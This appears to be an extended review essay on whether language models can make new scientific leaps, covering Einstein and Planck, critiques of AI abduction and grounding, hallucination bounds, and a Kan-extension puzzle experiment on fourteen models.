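Einstein assumed the equivalence principle, which says that gravity acts on everything alike. In Feynman's derivation, the principle follows from the third step. General relativity therefore does not need it as an axiom, and a reasoner could get to the equations without imagining a fall.

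The obvious objection is that Feynman already knew the answer when he worked this out in the early 1960s. Anyone who knows where a derivation ends can tell which branches to follow and when to stop. Step 2 shows how much this can matter. In 1913 the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström had a serious rival theory that, in later terms, used a spin-0 field. Nobody had seen starlight bend before 1919, so a purely deductive reasoner might have settled for Nordström's theory unless it took Mercury's orbit seriously. The route also begins from quantum field theory, which did not exist when Einstein developed general relativity and which took new premises of its own. Feynman's derivation shows that general relativity can be reached without the elevator thought experiment, but not that anyone could have found another route in 1907.

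### Farmer's identity abduction

Farmer's case against the need for a body rests on what he calls identity abduction, which is inferring that two separately developed structures are the same object. The reasoner must propose the match without having been given it, and must say which parts correspond. The match must also have a consequence that someone can check after the guess is made. Unlike a loose analogy, a claim of identity fails if even one property doesn't match.

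Farmer thinks that scientific diagrams make such matches visible. Physicists draw a spin-2 field as short lines without a single arrowhead, because a plain line looks the same after half a turn and so does the field. Specialists in gravitational waves, in the afterglow of the Big Bang and in galaxy surveys all adopted this way of drawing, although they use different words for what they draw. His proposed system, the Abduction Loop, searches for such coincidences in six stages:

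1. **Generating representations.** The system draws a theory in several standard ways, for example as a map on a sphere or as a chart of boxes and arrows.
2. **Extracting motifs.** A model that handles both images and text picks out the elements of each drawing and records their structure, such as symmetry and direction of flow.
3. **Putting motifs in a common form.** The system groups motifs by the mathematical property they encode, not by how they look.
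4. **Searching other fields.** It looks for figures elsewhere in science that contain the same motifs.
5. **Proposing an identity.** It states exactly which objects in the two theories correspond.
6. **Trying to refute it.** Algebra software, a numerical test or a second model compares properties that would have to agree if the two were really the same.

If no candidate survives, the system abstains. Farmer makes this the default outcome and expects most candidates to fail. A false discovery is therefore a worse error for the system than a missed one.

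The design comes from a single episode in July 2026. Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model that accepts images, received a figure about gravitational-wave memory, the lasting displacement that a passing wave leaves behind. The instruction was to search the web for similar-looking images and examine their sources for ideas. The model proposed that the mathematics in the figure was the same as the mathematics astronomers use to map unseen mass from the distorted images of galaxies. On a sphere, one can break any pattern into components numbered $\ell = 0, 1, 2, \dots$, from coarse to fine. Apart from a constant, both theories multiply each component by

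$$(\ell-1)\,\ell\,(\ell+1)(\ell+2).$$

This is zero for $\ell = 0$ and $\ell = 1$, so both theories lose the same coarse components.

If this episode counts as abduction, it refutes the claim that abduction always requires a body. But one episode doesn't show how often a model would succeed, as Farmer acknowledges. A person supplied the search strategy, the figure contained labels and equations, and the same workflow that produced the idea also checked it. Farmer also cannot rule out that earlier sessions leaked relevant information. He has designed a benchmark of thirty figures, DAB-30, which includes decoys that look right but break an essential property. He reports no runs of it, so the Abduction Loop remains a proposal, with no results yet on how well current models carry it out.

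The episode also falls short of the leap Zahavy is asking about, because the model connected two existing theories and added no new physical premise to either. Farmer does not expect the method to produce causal explanations or mechanisms. Balani and Panda suggest that the equivalence principle might be an identity abduction too, since it identifies inertial with gravitational mass. But experimenters already knew that the two were equal, and Einstein's extension of the principle to light and clocks could not have been found by comparing two formulas. Because Claude Fable 5 had learned from images, even a confirmed success would not show that text is enough. Farmer's planned comparison of full figures with equations alone and prose alone would be more informative.

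### Planck's quantum

Balani and Panda offer a case with a new physical premise and no bodily experience. In 1900 Max Planck was trying to explain the radiation from a blackbody, an ideal object that absorbs all the light falling on it and glows when hot. Classical physics gives every mode of vibration the same average energy, $k_B T$, where $T$ is the temperature and $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant. The number of modes increases with the square of the frequency $\nu$, so the energy at each frequency is

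$$u(\nu) = \frac{8\pi\nu^2}{c^3}\, k_B T.$$

Added up over all frequencies, this is infinite, a result known as the ultraviolet catastrophe. Planck let an oscillator exchange energy only in units of $E = h\nu$, where $h$ is a new constant. The average energy then becomes

$$\langle E \rangle = \frac{h\nu}{e^{h\nu/k_BT} - 1}.$$

At low frequencies the average energy is almost exactly $k_BT$. At high frequencies the available heat is unlikely to supply even a single unit, so the average falls towards zero and the total stays finite.

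Balani and Panda write that Planck made this move because he could not accept an infinite energy, and that there was "no dataset to compress" that pointed towards it. The history differs on both points. Planck had been working with Wien's law, which gives a finite total energy and fitted the measurements well at high frequencies. In autumn 1900, Heinrich Rubens and Ferdinand Kurlbaum measured the far infrared in Berlin and found that Wien's law failed at low frequencies, the opposite end of the spectrum from the supposed catastrophe. Planck found a formula that fitted the whole spectrum in October and presented a derivation in December. Paul Ehrenfest coined "ultraviolet catastrophe" only in 1911. The historian Thomas Kuhn argued that in 1900 Planck did not yet mean that an oscillator's energy was really discrete.

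Balani and Panda's own evidence fits this order of events. They quote Planck's recollection that "a theoretical interpretation had to be found at any cost", which makes sense if he already had a formula to interpret. They also concede that the formula fitted the existing data without assuming quanta.

Planck relied heavily on precise data, so his case is a poor example of a leap made without data, but it is still a good example of one made without a body. He worked backwards from a formula to an assumption that would yield it. He borrowed Boltzmann's relation $S = k_B \ln W$, in which the entropy $S$ depends on the number $W$ of ways to distribute the energy, and he could count those ways only if the energy came in pieces. Picturing an oscillator may draw on the memory of real springs, but if that counts as embodied simulation, so does nearly all of physics, and the claim no longer distinguishes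 Einstein's elevator from ordinary calculation.

### Whether error must have a physical cost

Having dismissed the body, Balani and Panda propose another missing ingredient. They hold that a system can generate a genuinely new axiom only if being wrong costs it something physically. If $\varepsilon$ is the size of its error and $E_{\text{cost}}$ the energy it spends, their criterion is

$$\frac{\partial E_{\text{cost}}}{\partial \varepsilon} > 0.$$

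Keeping a bad rule then takes more and more energy until the system revises it. They argue that a language model with fixed weights is under no such pressure, because the hardware uses no more energy to produce a false sentence than a true one.

Their examples do not support the criterion. The formula requires a cost for being wrong, but Ludwig Boltzmann, whose defence of atoms they describe as professionally and personally costly, was right. Einstein gave up on a simple repair to Newton's theory because of differences in falling that were too small to measure, so a cost proportional to the error would have been negligible. Since they present the criterion as necessary, one such case is enough to refute it, unless "cost" can also mean a physicist's private dissatisfaction, which would be hard to measure in joules.

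Whether AI systems fail the test is also less clear than Balani and Panda suggest. A language model that submits each proposal to a checker, and has to try again whenever the checker rejects it, uses more energy the more often it is wrong. If that satisfies the criterion, ordinary software can supply what AI systems are said to lack. Otherwise, the criterion needs a narrower definition of cost than the formula gives.

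The formal part of the argument concerns entropy, here a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

$$H_t = -\sum_i P(v_i \mid \text{ctx}_t)\, \log P(v_i \mid \text{ctx}_t).$$

$H_t$ is zero when the model is certain of the next token and large when many tokens are about equally likely. Theorem 1 in their paper correctly states that once the model's internal numbers and sampling temperature are fixed, $H_t$ depends only on the context, meaning the text so far. They then infer that $H_t$ does not depend on whether the context resembles the training data or goes beyond it.

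That does not follow, because whether a context is familiar is itself a fact about the context, given the model's training data, so entropy can vary with it. Similarly, a word's length depends only on the word, but German words may still be longer on average than English ones. The theorem does rule out a direct link between entropy and truth, because the calculation doesn't use the right answer. But a model could still have systematically higher entropy in unfamiliar contexts.

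Balani and Panda cite experiments by Ahmed Gamal Eldin (2026) on whether models actually are less certain there. He gave three Llama models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, tasks of increasing difficulty: recalling established results, reasoning about causes with new numbers, and extrapolating beyond anything their training was likely to cover. The largest model answered every recall question correctly but only 17% of the extrapolation questions, while its entropy differed by 0.011 nats (units based on natural logarithms) between the two kinds of task. In a test of GPT-4o-mini on 1,000 examples, accuracy varied by 33.2 percentage points and entropy by 0.019 nats.

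These models were poorly calibrated by this measure, since their entropy predicted almost none of their failures. But averaging entropy over a whole answer may hide doubt about a single important token. Suppose a model gives even odds to two numbers at one token of a 50-token answer. That token has an entropy of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats, but it adds only 0.014 to the average, about as much as the differences Gamal Eldin found. The models also predate the widespread training of models to work through a problem at length and check their own steps. GPT-4o-mini came out in July 2024, and open Llama models of these sizes date from the same period.

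Balani and Panda describe a test that could count against their view. They suggest building hardware that keeps learning while it runs and uses more energy the larger the error it has to correct. If such a system's hypotheses got worse on complex problems just as quickly as an ordinary model's do, then the lack of an energy penalty for error would not explain the ordinary model's failures. They have not run this test.

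## Arguments that learning from text sets the limit

Other arguments for a limit are based on the fact that language models learn from text people have already written, rather than on Einstein's biography. According to these arguments, either that text or the way a model uses it lacks something that a new premise requires.

### A stochastic core

Floridi and colleagues restrict their argument to models that handle only text and write it token by token. In their view, such a model does not explicitly represent causes or truth, and it does not test what it writes against the world. They conclude that these models have a "stochastic" (random) core and only appear to perform abduction.

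One of their examples is a car that won't start on a cold morning. A model lists a weak battery and thick oil as possible causes and ranks the battery as more likely, as a mechanic would. They argue that it does this because people who write about cars that won't start in the cold usually blame the battery.

Randomness alone can't be the problem. Suppose that in 1,000 nights it rains on 200 and a sprinkler runs on 50 others, and that either leaves the lawn wet. A program simulates nights at random and discards every night that ends with a dry lawn. Of the 250 nights left, 200 had rain, so the program gives rain a probability of 80%. Each step depends on chance, but the answer is the one that Bayes' theorem requires:

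$$P(h \mid e) \propto P(e \mid h)\, P(h),$$

where *h* is the hypothesis and *e* the evidence. Floridi and colleagues accept that probabilistic programs can find the best explanation in this way, for example in medical diagnosis. Their objection must therefore be that a language model assigns probabilities to tokens and not to events. But a system that predicts tokens may still represent events along the way. Chess commentary, for instance, is easier to predict for a system that keeps track of the pieces. Whether a given model does this is a question about its internal workings, and researchers can investigate it by examining them.

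A model's output is weaker evidence. Floridi and colleagues concede that a machine's hypothesis may be identical to a person's and so "indistinguishable at the output". They predict a difference on altered puzzles, where people adapt and a model may fail. But when a model outperforms people, they suggest that it had seen many similar examples in training. If failures on unfamiliar puzzles support the theory and successes only show that the puzzles were familiar, no score can count against it. A fair test would use problems written after the model's training ended, with the standard for success fixed in advance.

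If no output could ever distinguish real abduction from its appearance, the argument would set no limit on discovery, just as Searle's Chinese room sets none. The distinction would still matter for trust because, as Floridi and colleagues point out, a bare model generates explanations without checking them, so a reader may mistake a guess for knowledge. They add that if a model needed an extra "abduction engine", that would prove their point. This is a fair claim about the bare model, but it doesn't settle what a model can do with tools for running code or consulting sources.

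### Borrowed meaning

A related argument uses category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies objects through the arrows between them. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, draw two routes from a person with a question, *H*, to claims about the world, Pred(*W*). On the human route, the person consults what other people have written, *C*, and interprets it:

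$$H \to C \to \mathrm{Pred}(W).$$

On the machine route, the person turns the question into tokens, *C′*, gives them to a trained model from the set *G*, receives an output, *O*, and interprets that:

$$H \to C' \to G \times C' \to O \to \mathrm{Pred}(W).$$

The machine route leaves out the separate arrow from *H* to *W*, which stands for experience, such as looking at snow. A person also carries out the last step, so on this account the output has no meaning until somebody reads it. The model learns that people write "Paris is the capital of France", and the sentence is about Paris only because the people who wrote it had some connection to the city. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé conclude that language models get around the grounding problem rather than solve it, by using symbols that people have already grounded.

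People rely on borrowed grounding too. Adams and Leverrier used other people's records of Uranus's positions to work out where Neptune should be. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé can reply that the two astronomers had seen planets themselves and had to answer to colleagues for their claims. That difference is real, but it does not show that borrowed meanings can't combine into a new claim. For example, every word in the sentence "Gravity and uniform acceleration are locally indistinguishable" already had a meaning in 1907.

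Their definition of success creates a further problem. A model is sound on a question *h* if every claim it makes is one that an ideal reader could draw from reliable content:

$$P_{\mathrm{AI}}(h) \subseteq P_{\mathrm{human}}(h).$$

If the question is what photosynthesis needs, "light and carbon dioxide" passes despite leaving out water, while "light, carbon dioxide and soil" fails. Refusing to answer always passes, because a refusal makes no claims and the empty set is a subset of every set. A claim that goes beyond the reliable content counts as a hallucination even if it happens to be true, as Floridi, Jia and Tohmé acknowledge.

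How this applies to Einstein depends on what "could draw" means. If it covers everything a brilliant reader might infer from the physics literature of 1907, a model that stated the equivalence principle may still be sound. If it covers only what that literature supported, the same model would be unsound. Under either reading, the definition doesn't show what a model can produce.

The missing experience arrow, on the other hand, is a fact engineers can change. An agent that orders a chemical test and reads the measurement receives information that no human wrote down. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé object that even a robot processes only digital representations of sensor data. But the human optic nerve carries electrical pulses, so they need to explain why those pulses can ground a symbol and digital signals can't.

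### New language and the people who invent it

OpenAI reported a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. Days later, the sociologist of science Harry Collins argued in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language* that such successes would not extend to the frontier of science. He accepts that computers can make discoveries in a closed space, where the rules are fixed or somebody has already cleaned the data. He includes much of molecular biology, because its researchers now agree on what the basic entities are. At the frontier, scientists still have to decide what to look for and what counts as a result. In his view, they do this as a community that invents new language, and a model outside the community cannot take part.

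An early gas laser shows what such a community knows. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) reports that people who worked from the circuit diagram put the heavy capacitor on the bench, and the laser failed. People who had spent time with a successful group copied its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down above the top electrode. This shortened the connecting lead and so lowered its inductance, its opposition to sudden changes in current. Builders could do this without knowing why it worked, and the explanation became common knowledge only later. A model trained on the early documents would have had the circuit diagram but no description of how to mount the capacitor.

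The example is good evidence that new knowledge often spreads by talk before anyone writes it down, but it doesn't show that only a group can originate an idea. Collins and Thorne themselves say that a new idea may come from individual brilliance, chance or even craziness before experts contest and refine it. On that account, a model could supply the idea and people could do that work. The equivalence principle also shows that new premises don't always need new words.

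Collins and Thorne's second reason for doubt is that a model may be unable to tell a promising idea from a hopeless one. Collins once sent gravitational-wave physicists a professionally written paper that attacked their method. They ignored it for reasons that included its style, its unfamiliar journal and its author's record. Few of these criteria appear in any textbook. One of the physicists acknowledged the risk of "missing an unknown Einstein".

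Agents that work beside scientists could meet much of the condition. Collins and Thorne can imagine a model joining the gravitational-wave physicists and learning from their conversation, as Collins did over 45 years. They think it would still lack a general apprenticeship in physics, which Collins lacked too. They also count emails and text messages as conversation once people know each other. An agent with access to a laboratory's meetings, messages and failed experiments would receive a good deal of what they say models lack. It might learn less than an apprentice if it only took notes and its weights stayed fixed, but that limit would come from how people set up the agent. Collins and Thorne's main worry about feeding speech to models is that nobody could control what the models absorbed.

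Language models already influence how people talk. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, analysed 737,083 hours of podcast conversation and found that words ChatGPT favours, such as "delve" and "meticulous", abruptly became more common after its release. In an experiment with 496 people, a short conversation with a chatbot led participants to adopt its words. These words already existed, so the result shows that models can influence a language community but not that they can invent concepts. Better evidence against Collins would be a concept that a model coined and specialists then used to decide what counts as data.

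Collins and Thorne also ran a test based on the Monty Hall puzzle. A contestant picks one of three boxes, which hold one car and two goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another box to reveal a goat and offers a switch. Switching raises the chance of winning the car from 1/3 to 2/3. In April 2025 they gave 20 language models a version set after an apocalypse, and every model advised switching. All ten people whose answers they kept considered that a survivor might prefer a goat, but the sample was small and they had discarded four other human answers. They expect later models to pass once people have discussed this version in print, and would attribute that success to the discussion. Anyone repeating the test therefore needs an unpublished twist.

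### The price of a discovery in hallucinations

Discoveries and hallucinations are both statements that the training data did not contain. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved a lower limit on how often calibrated models produce false statements of this kind. Their result concerns arbitrary facts that can't be worked out from a rule, such as what someone ate for lunch last Tuesday.

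1. Count the statements that appear exactly once in the training data, and divide by the size of the data. This share, the monofact rate $\hat\mu$, estimates how likely the next statement from the same source is to be new. If half of a large sample consists of one-offs, about half of what comes next will be new too.
2. Assume the model is calibrated, which means that its probabilities match real frequencies on average. It then gives unseen statements a total probability of about $\hat\mu$.
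3. Far more unseen statements are false than true, so nearly all of that probability goes to false ones.

The hallucination rate is therefore at least

$$\hat\mu - \text{miscalibration} - \text{small corrections}.$$

If half of the posts about people's lunches appear only once, a calibrated model that writes such posts will invent about half of them. Kalai and Vempala exempt facts that follow rules, such as arithmetic. They also say hallucination is not inevitable, because later training can reduce it, though it makes the model less calibrated.

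Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, extend this reasoning to discoveries, which they define as true statements absent from the training data. They first show that the original assumptions make discoveries extremely unlikely. Kalai and Vempala assume that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and that false statements vastly outnumber true ones. Each unseen statement then has at most about an $e^{-m}$ chance of being true, where *m* measures how rare truths are. A model's total probability of stating an unseen truth is a weighted average of these chances, so it has the same upper limit. For *m* = 20, that limit is about two in a billion.

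The ceiling applies to every learning method, so a human scientist under the same assumptions could discover nothing either. This is a reason to doubt that the assumptions describe science. *Innovation* (Das and Srivastava, 2026) restates a looser version that Kalai and Vempala also considered, in which an unseen statement's chance of being true may differ from the average by a factor of up to *r*. If the average is two in a billion and *r* = 1,000, even the most promising candidate has at most two chances in a million.

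Uzunoglu and colleagues instead divide all statements into three bands. The observed band contains what the training data contained. The frontier contains candidates that the data make plausible without settling, each with a probability of being true between α and β. Everything else falls in the arbitrary band, where the original assumptions still hold. Let γ be the share of the model's frontier output that is true, on average. Then

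$$\frac{\text{discoveries}}{\text{frontier hallucinations}} = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}.$$

For γ = 0.2 the ratio is 0.2/0.8, or one discovery for every four frontier hallucinations. Suppose such a model writes 1,000 statements, of which 300 are new, and a third of the new ones fall in the arbitrary band:

| Band | Statements | True | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 700 | 700 | 0 |
| Frontier | 200 | 40 | 160 |
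| Arbitrary | 100 | about 0 | about 100 |

If the arbitrary band is included, there are 6.5 false statements for every discovery. Uzunoglu and colleagues also prove upper and lower bounds on the rate of discovery. If calibration is perfect and the corrections are negligible, the upper bound is $\beta\hat\mu$ and the lower bound is $\alpha(1-\rho)\hat\mu$, where ρ is the share of new statements that fall in the arbitrary band. With $\hat\mu$ = 0.3, α = 0.1, β = 0.3 and ρ = 1/3, discoveries must make up between 2% and 9% of the output, and in the example they make up 4%.

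These formulas assume that the model has no information beyond its training data. A proof checker supplies new information, so it can reject the 260 false statements and keep the 40 true ones. The exchange rate then measures wasted effort, which matters far more when a check takes a year in a laboratory than when it takes a second.

Uzunoglu and colleagues tested the theory by training two open models on materials data. The training sets were the same size, but the share of examples whose combination of chemical elements appeared only once ranged from 0 to 100%. The models then had to name the exact formulas of materials added to a database later. As this share rose, one model's success rate in 16 attempts increased from 21.3% to 27.8%. The trend also appeared when every training set had the same number of different element combinations. It disappeared when the model went through the data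 three or five times, which made its calibration worse, as the theory predicts.

The experiment supports a link between rare facts and discovery, but the task was generation rather than invention, because the prompt supplied the elements and the desired properties and left only a formula to find. Whether a model could make a jump depends on whether the new premise lies on the frontier. If the physics of 1907 made the equivalence principle a plausible candidate, a model trained on that physics would propose it at some rate, along with a proportionate number of bad ideas. If the principle lay in the arbitrary band, the model would almost never propose it. Uzunoglu and colleagues admit that α and β are hard to estimate, and nobody has measured them for the physics of 1907.

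### Generalising into a new dimension

The philosopher Toby Ord (2024), in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, describes the difficulty geometrically, using the example of weather stations along a straight east-west road. Estimating the temperature between two stations is interpolation, and estimating it on the road beyond the last station is extrapolation. Ord uses "hyperpolation" for estimating it in a field north of the road, because all the stations are equally far north.

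Interpolation covers every point that is a weighted average of the data points, with no negative weights. Extrapolation covers the additional points that can be reached if weights can be negative but still add up to 1. Hyperpolation covers all the remaining points.

It may seem that the data could say nothing about the field, but sometimes they suggest an answer. Suppose someone measures heights along the line *y* = 1 and finds that they follow the curve

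$$f(x) = \sqrt{x^2 + 1}.$$

Replacing the 1 with $y^2$ gives a surface:

$$f(x,y) = \sqrt{x^2 + y^2}.$$

This is a cone whose height at any point equals the distance from the origin. At *x* = 3, *y* = 4 it predicts a height of 5. A rival surface repeats the original curve unchanged at every *y* and predicts $\sqrt{10}$, about 3.16, there. Both fit every measurement. Ord prefers the cone because it has no arbitrary constant, which makes the whole surface simpler than the slice. He connects this with abduction, since the cone is a simple hypothesis that would explain the curve. The step to general relativity was similar in that, as Norton describes it, the spacetime of special relativity turned out to be a special case of something more general.

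Ord suggested in 2024 that AI systems lacked fundamental creativity because they were poor at hyperpolation, citing an apparent absence of new results in mathematics or science from such models. That evidence no longer holds. Uzunoglu and colleagues mention that a model contributed to a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra.

The stronger claim that models "only interpolate" is false if taken literally. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) shows that when data have many dimensions, a new example almost never lies between the old ones. For example, given 100 random points with 500 independent coordinates, a new point falls within the range of the old ones on any one coordinate with probability 99/101, and on all 500 with probability $(99/101)^{500}$, less than one in 20,000.

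The same example shows a problem with Ord's strict definition. A hundred points span at most 99 dimensions, so in a 500-dimensional space nearly every new point counts as hyperpolation, even an ordinary one. Ord suggests measuring distance from the curved region where real data cluster. But nobody has agreed on coordinates for scientific ideas, so it is hard to say whether an idea lies in a new dimension. Tests on surfaces avoid this problem. Researchers could give a system the heights along one line and ask it for the heights everywhere else, but they would have to choose unfamiliar shapes, because a language model's training text already describes common ones such as cones.

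Ord also describes systems that hyperpolate well. Some programs turn a single photograph into a short video, although a photograph contains no information about change over time. They can do this because they trained on many clips that show how scenes continue. Scientific writing likewise contains many examples of wider theories replacing narrower ones, and a language model might learn something general from them. Ord concludes more cautiously that specialised training may work better than hoping a general model will go beyond its data.

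Evolution is his other example. Random changes to DNA can produce bodies unlike any that exist, and the environment eliminates most of them. Over many generations, this process produced eyes and wings in the descendants of single-celled organisms, and no step required foresight. A language model can likewise write sentences that nobody has written before, but something outside its training text has to test them.

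## An experiment on abandoning the default answer

Most of the arguments so far concern what a language model could do in principle. The experiment that Shi and colleagues reported in August 2026 tests what models actually do when stated requirements exclude their default completion. They divide a jump into four steps:

1. **Default.** Establish how the reasoner completes partial data when nobody adds any requirements.
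2. **Override.** Add requirements that exclude this default, and see whether the reasoner finds a correct answer instead.
3. **Prediction.** Compare the new answer with observations that arrive later.
4. **Accumulation.** Build further jumps on top of it, and see which earlier commitments survive.

The experiment measures the override, with the default as a preliminary. Prediction and accumulation have mathematical definitions but no results yet.

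### Two standard ways to fill a gap

The definition of a default comes from category theory. In this experiment every object is a finite set, and every arrow is a table that sends each element of one set to an element of another. The solver sees some of the sets and tables and has to supply the rest.

Suppose a set *A* contains Paris, Lyon and Rome, and a set *C* contains France and Italy. A visible table *h* sends each city to its country. Between them lies a hidden set *B*, with an arrow *f* leading in and an arrow *g* leading out:

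$$A \xrightarrow{\;f\;} B \xrightarrow{\;g\;} C, \qquad g(f(x)) = h(x).$$

The route through *B* has to give the right country for every city, but the data do not determine what *B* contains. Two completions use only the existing data. In the left Kan extension, *B* is a copy of *A*, so Paris and Lyon stay separate until *g* maps them to the same country. In the right Kan extension, *B* is a copy of *C*, so *f* already maps both cities to the same element.

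The left extension can be translated into any other completion in exactly one way that leaves the data unchanged, by sending each city wherever that completion's *f* sends it. Any other completion can be translated into the right extension in exactly one such way, by sending each element of *B* to the country it leads to. Other completions may contain extra elements that no city reaches.

Shi and colleagues guess that a language model defaults to the Kan extensions. The guess does not follow from anything above, and they test it separately.

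### The seed puzzle

In the smallest puzzle, which they call the seed, *A* and *C* have one element each. The prompt describes a signal pipeline with stages named NARV, QUILB and SORM, in invented words so that the model can't recall the answer from its training text. QUILB is the hidden set *B*. It has an additional arrow *t* that leads from *B* back to *B* and so rearranges its elements, subject to three rules:

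$$t(f(x)) = f(x), \qquad g(t(y)) = g(y), \qquad t(t(y)) = y.$$

Under these rules, *t* leaves the element that *f* reaches where it is, its rearrangements don't show up in *C*, and applying it twice puts every element back. The last rule means that *t* can move elements only by swapping them in pairs. Both Kan extensions give *B* a single element, so *t* does nothing.

The prompt then requires that *t* move something and that *B* have at most three elements. Let *u* be the element that *f* reaches. Since *t* keeps *u* in place, it has to swap two other elements, *v* and *w*. Given the size limit, *B* must therefore be {*u*, *v*, *w*}. Nothing in the visible data corresponds to *v* or *w*, so the solver has to invent them.

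The answer format allows up to four elements in *B*, which gives 25 possible completions:

| Elements in *B* | Choices of *u* | Ways for *t* to treat the rest | Completions | Meet both requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 (no swap, or one) | 6 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 (no swap, or one of three) | 16 | 0 |

Twelve of the four-element completions contain a swap, but they exceed the size limit. The three correct completions differ only in the name of the element that stays put. Renaming the elements turns any one into either of the others, so they are a single structure and a grader can accept any of them.

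Larger puzzles link several hidden sets in a chain. Each set has its own rearrangement, which must return every element to its place after *p* repetitions, where *p* is prime. The requirements then force each hidden set to contain one fixed element and a cycle of *p* invented ones. If *p* were 4, a swap would also return everything to its place after four repetitions, so a smaller set would qualify and the puzzle would have more than one answer. Shi and colleagues prove that with primes the answer is unique up to renaming, however long the chain. With three hidden sets and a swap in each, 27 of the 1,257,409 permitted completions are correct.

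The left and right Kan extensions coincide in both the seed and the chains, but they differ in another family of puzzles. If *A* has two elements and *C* has one, the left extension gives *B* two elements and the right extension gives it one. To meet the requirements, however, *B* must have four elements, because *f* must send the two inputs to different elements and *t* must have another pair to swap.

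### Calibration, controls and chance

A model can answer the seed puzzle correctly without overriding the default, because it may never have favoured the default. The experimenters therefore ran calibration calls that replaced the requirements with neutral filler and kept everything else the same. If the model usually returns a Kan extension in these calls, it has a default to override.

They also ran matched controls, in which the requirements make the default answer correct. The seed puzzle's control limits *B* to one element. A program that ignored the requirements and always returned the default would pass every control and fail every constrained puzzle.

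In an earlier version of the paper, Shi and colleagues say that three results together would support the view that language models can't jump: the model returns the default in calibration, keeps returning it after the requirements exclude it, and passes the controls. If the model also failed the controls, the more likely explanation would be that it can't fill in tables of this kind. If it did not return the default in calibration, the test would be inconclusive. Even all three results wouldn't show why the model kept returning the default. It might do so because it lacks sensory experience, as Zahavy would expect, or because its training rewarded short answers.

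To rule out luck, the study compares each model with a guesser that picks at random among all permitted completions. For the seed, this guesser is right 3 times in 25, or 12%. The lowest chance level in the study is $6.1 \times 10^{-10}$, but chance levels do not measure difficulty. In the chain with two hidden sets and a swap in each, raising the permitted size of a hidden set from four elements to five increases the number of completions from 4,387 to 117,867. This lowers the chance level from 0.21% to 0.0076%, although the correct answer stays the same and is no harder to deduce.

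### What the fourteen models did

The experimenters used an online service to test four models: DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna Pro. They ran ten open models, whose weights anyone can download, on their own hardware. The test set has 259 puzzles but only 25 distinct structures, because many of the puzzles differ only in their invented words. The experimenters tested the four online models on only nine of these structures.

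The models returned the excluded default only once in 13,300 constrained answers, but only 7,135 of those answers, about 54%, were correct. Another 2,588 broke one of the rules, and five were valid completions that missed a requirement. The remaining 3,571 were unusable, almost always because the model reached its output limit before it finished.

The best evidence of models overriding a default answer comes from GPT-5.6 Luna Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the nine original chains, they returned the default in 106 of 108 calibration calls, so they clearly had a default. With the requirements in place, 159 of their 162 answers were correct, and they passed all 54 controls.

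For a fair comparison across models, a puzzle should count for more if the model really did favour the default on it. Shi and colleagues therefore weight each puzzle *i* by $d_i$, the share of calibration calls that returned the default:

$$\text{weighted accuracy} = \frac{\sum_i d_i\, a_i}{\sum_i d_i},$$

where $a_i$ is the share of correct constrained answers. Suppose a model returns the default in three quarters of its calibration calls on one puzzle and a quarter on another. If it always solves the former and solves the latter half the time, its weighted accuracy is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875. A selection of the results follows. Random guessing would score below 0.12 everywhere.

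| Model | Original chains | Larger set of chains | Puzzles with two defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.000 | not tested | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.978 | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-5.6 Luna Pro | 0.954 | not tested | not tested |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.800 | not tested | not tested |
| gpt-oss 20B | 0.974 | 0.965 | 0.982 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.971 | 0.886 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.747 | 0.634 | 0.997 |
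| Qwen3.6 35B-A3B | 0.171 | 0.038 | 0.333 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.000 | 0.028 | 0.019 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.010 |

Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B failed almost completely. They are the only two of the fourteen models that answer without first writing a chain of thought. They passed all 72 of their controls on the original chains, so they could read the puzzles and fill in the tables. Their difficulty was in finding a correct replacement for the default answer, not in abandoning it, since only one response in the whole study gave the default.

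Qwen3 8B did far better with about a ninth of Llama's parameters, so size alone does not explain the failures. The lack of a chain of thought probably matters a great deal, because a solver has to work out how many elements it needs before it writes the tables. But these models also differ in age and training, and a cleaner comparison would run one model with its reasoning switched on and off. It is doubtful that Qwen2.5 72B had a default to override on the original chains, because its weighted chance level there equals that of a single puzzle, which implies that it returned the default on only one of the nine.

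Much of the failure among the other open models came from the output limit. When the experimenters repeated the original chains with four of these models and raised the limit from 12,000 to 18,000 tokens, correct answers rose from 177 to 353 out of 432, and answers cut off by the limit fell from 250 to 64. Of the answers the models finished, 97% were correct under the lower limit and 96% under the higher one. So the models had usually been on their way to a correct answer when they reached the limit.

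Qwen3.6 27B, one of the four, shows why calibration matters. With the larger limit, it solved 76 of 108 constrained puzzles but returned the default in only 4 of 72 calibration calls. It can solve the puzzles, but these figures don't show that it overrode a Kan default to do so.

The default answer is also short, which complicates the interpretation. On the original chains, a correct answer takes two to three times as many tokens. The experimenters measured the probability each open model assigned to the two answers as strings of text, and the default scored higher in 174 of 180 comparisons. When they averaged the score per token, it scored higher in only 132. Some of the apparent preference for Kan extensions may therefore be a preference for shorter answers.

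Kan extensions also describe the models' usual answers less well when the data are richer. One puzzle has two elements at each end, so its left and right extensions are equally long. In 600 calibration calls on it, the open models returned the left extension 228 times and the right one 30 times, but also returned 146 valid completions that were neither.

### Whether this is only constraint solving

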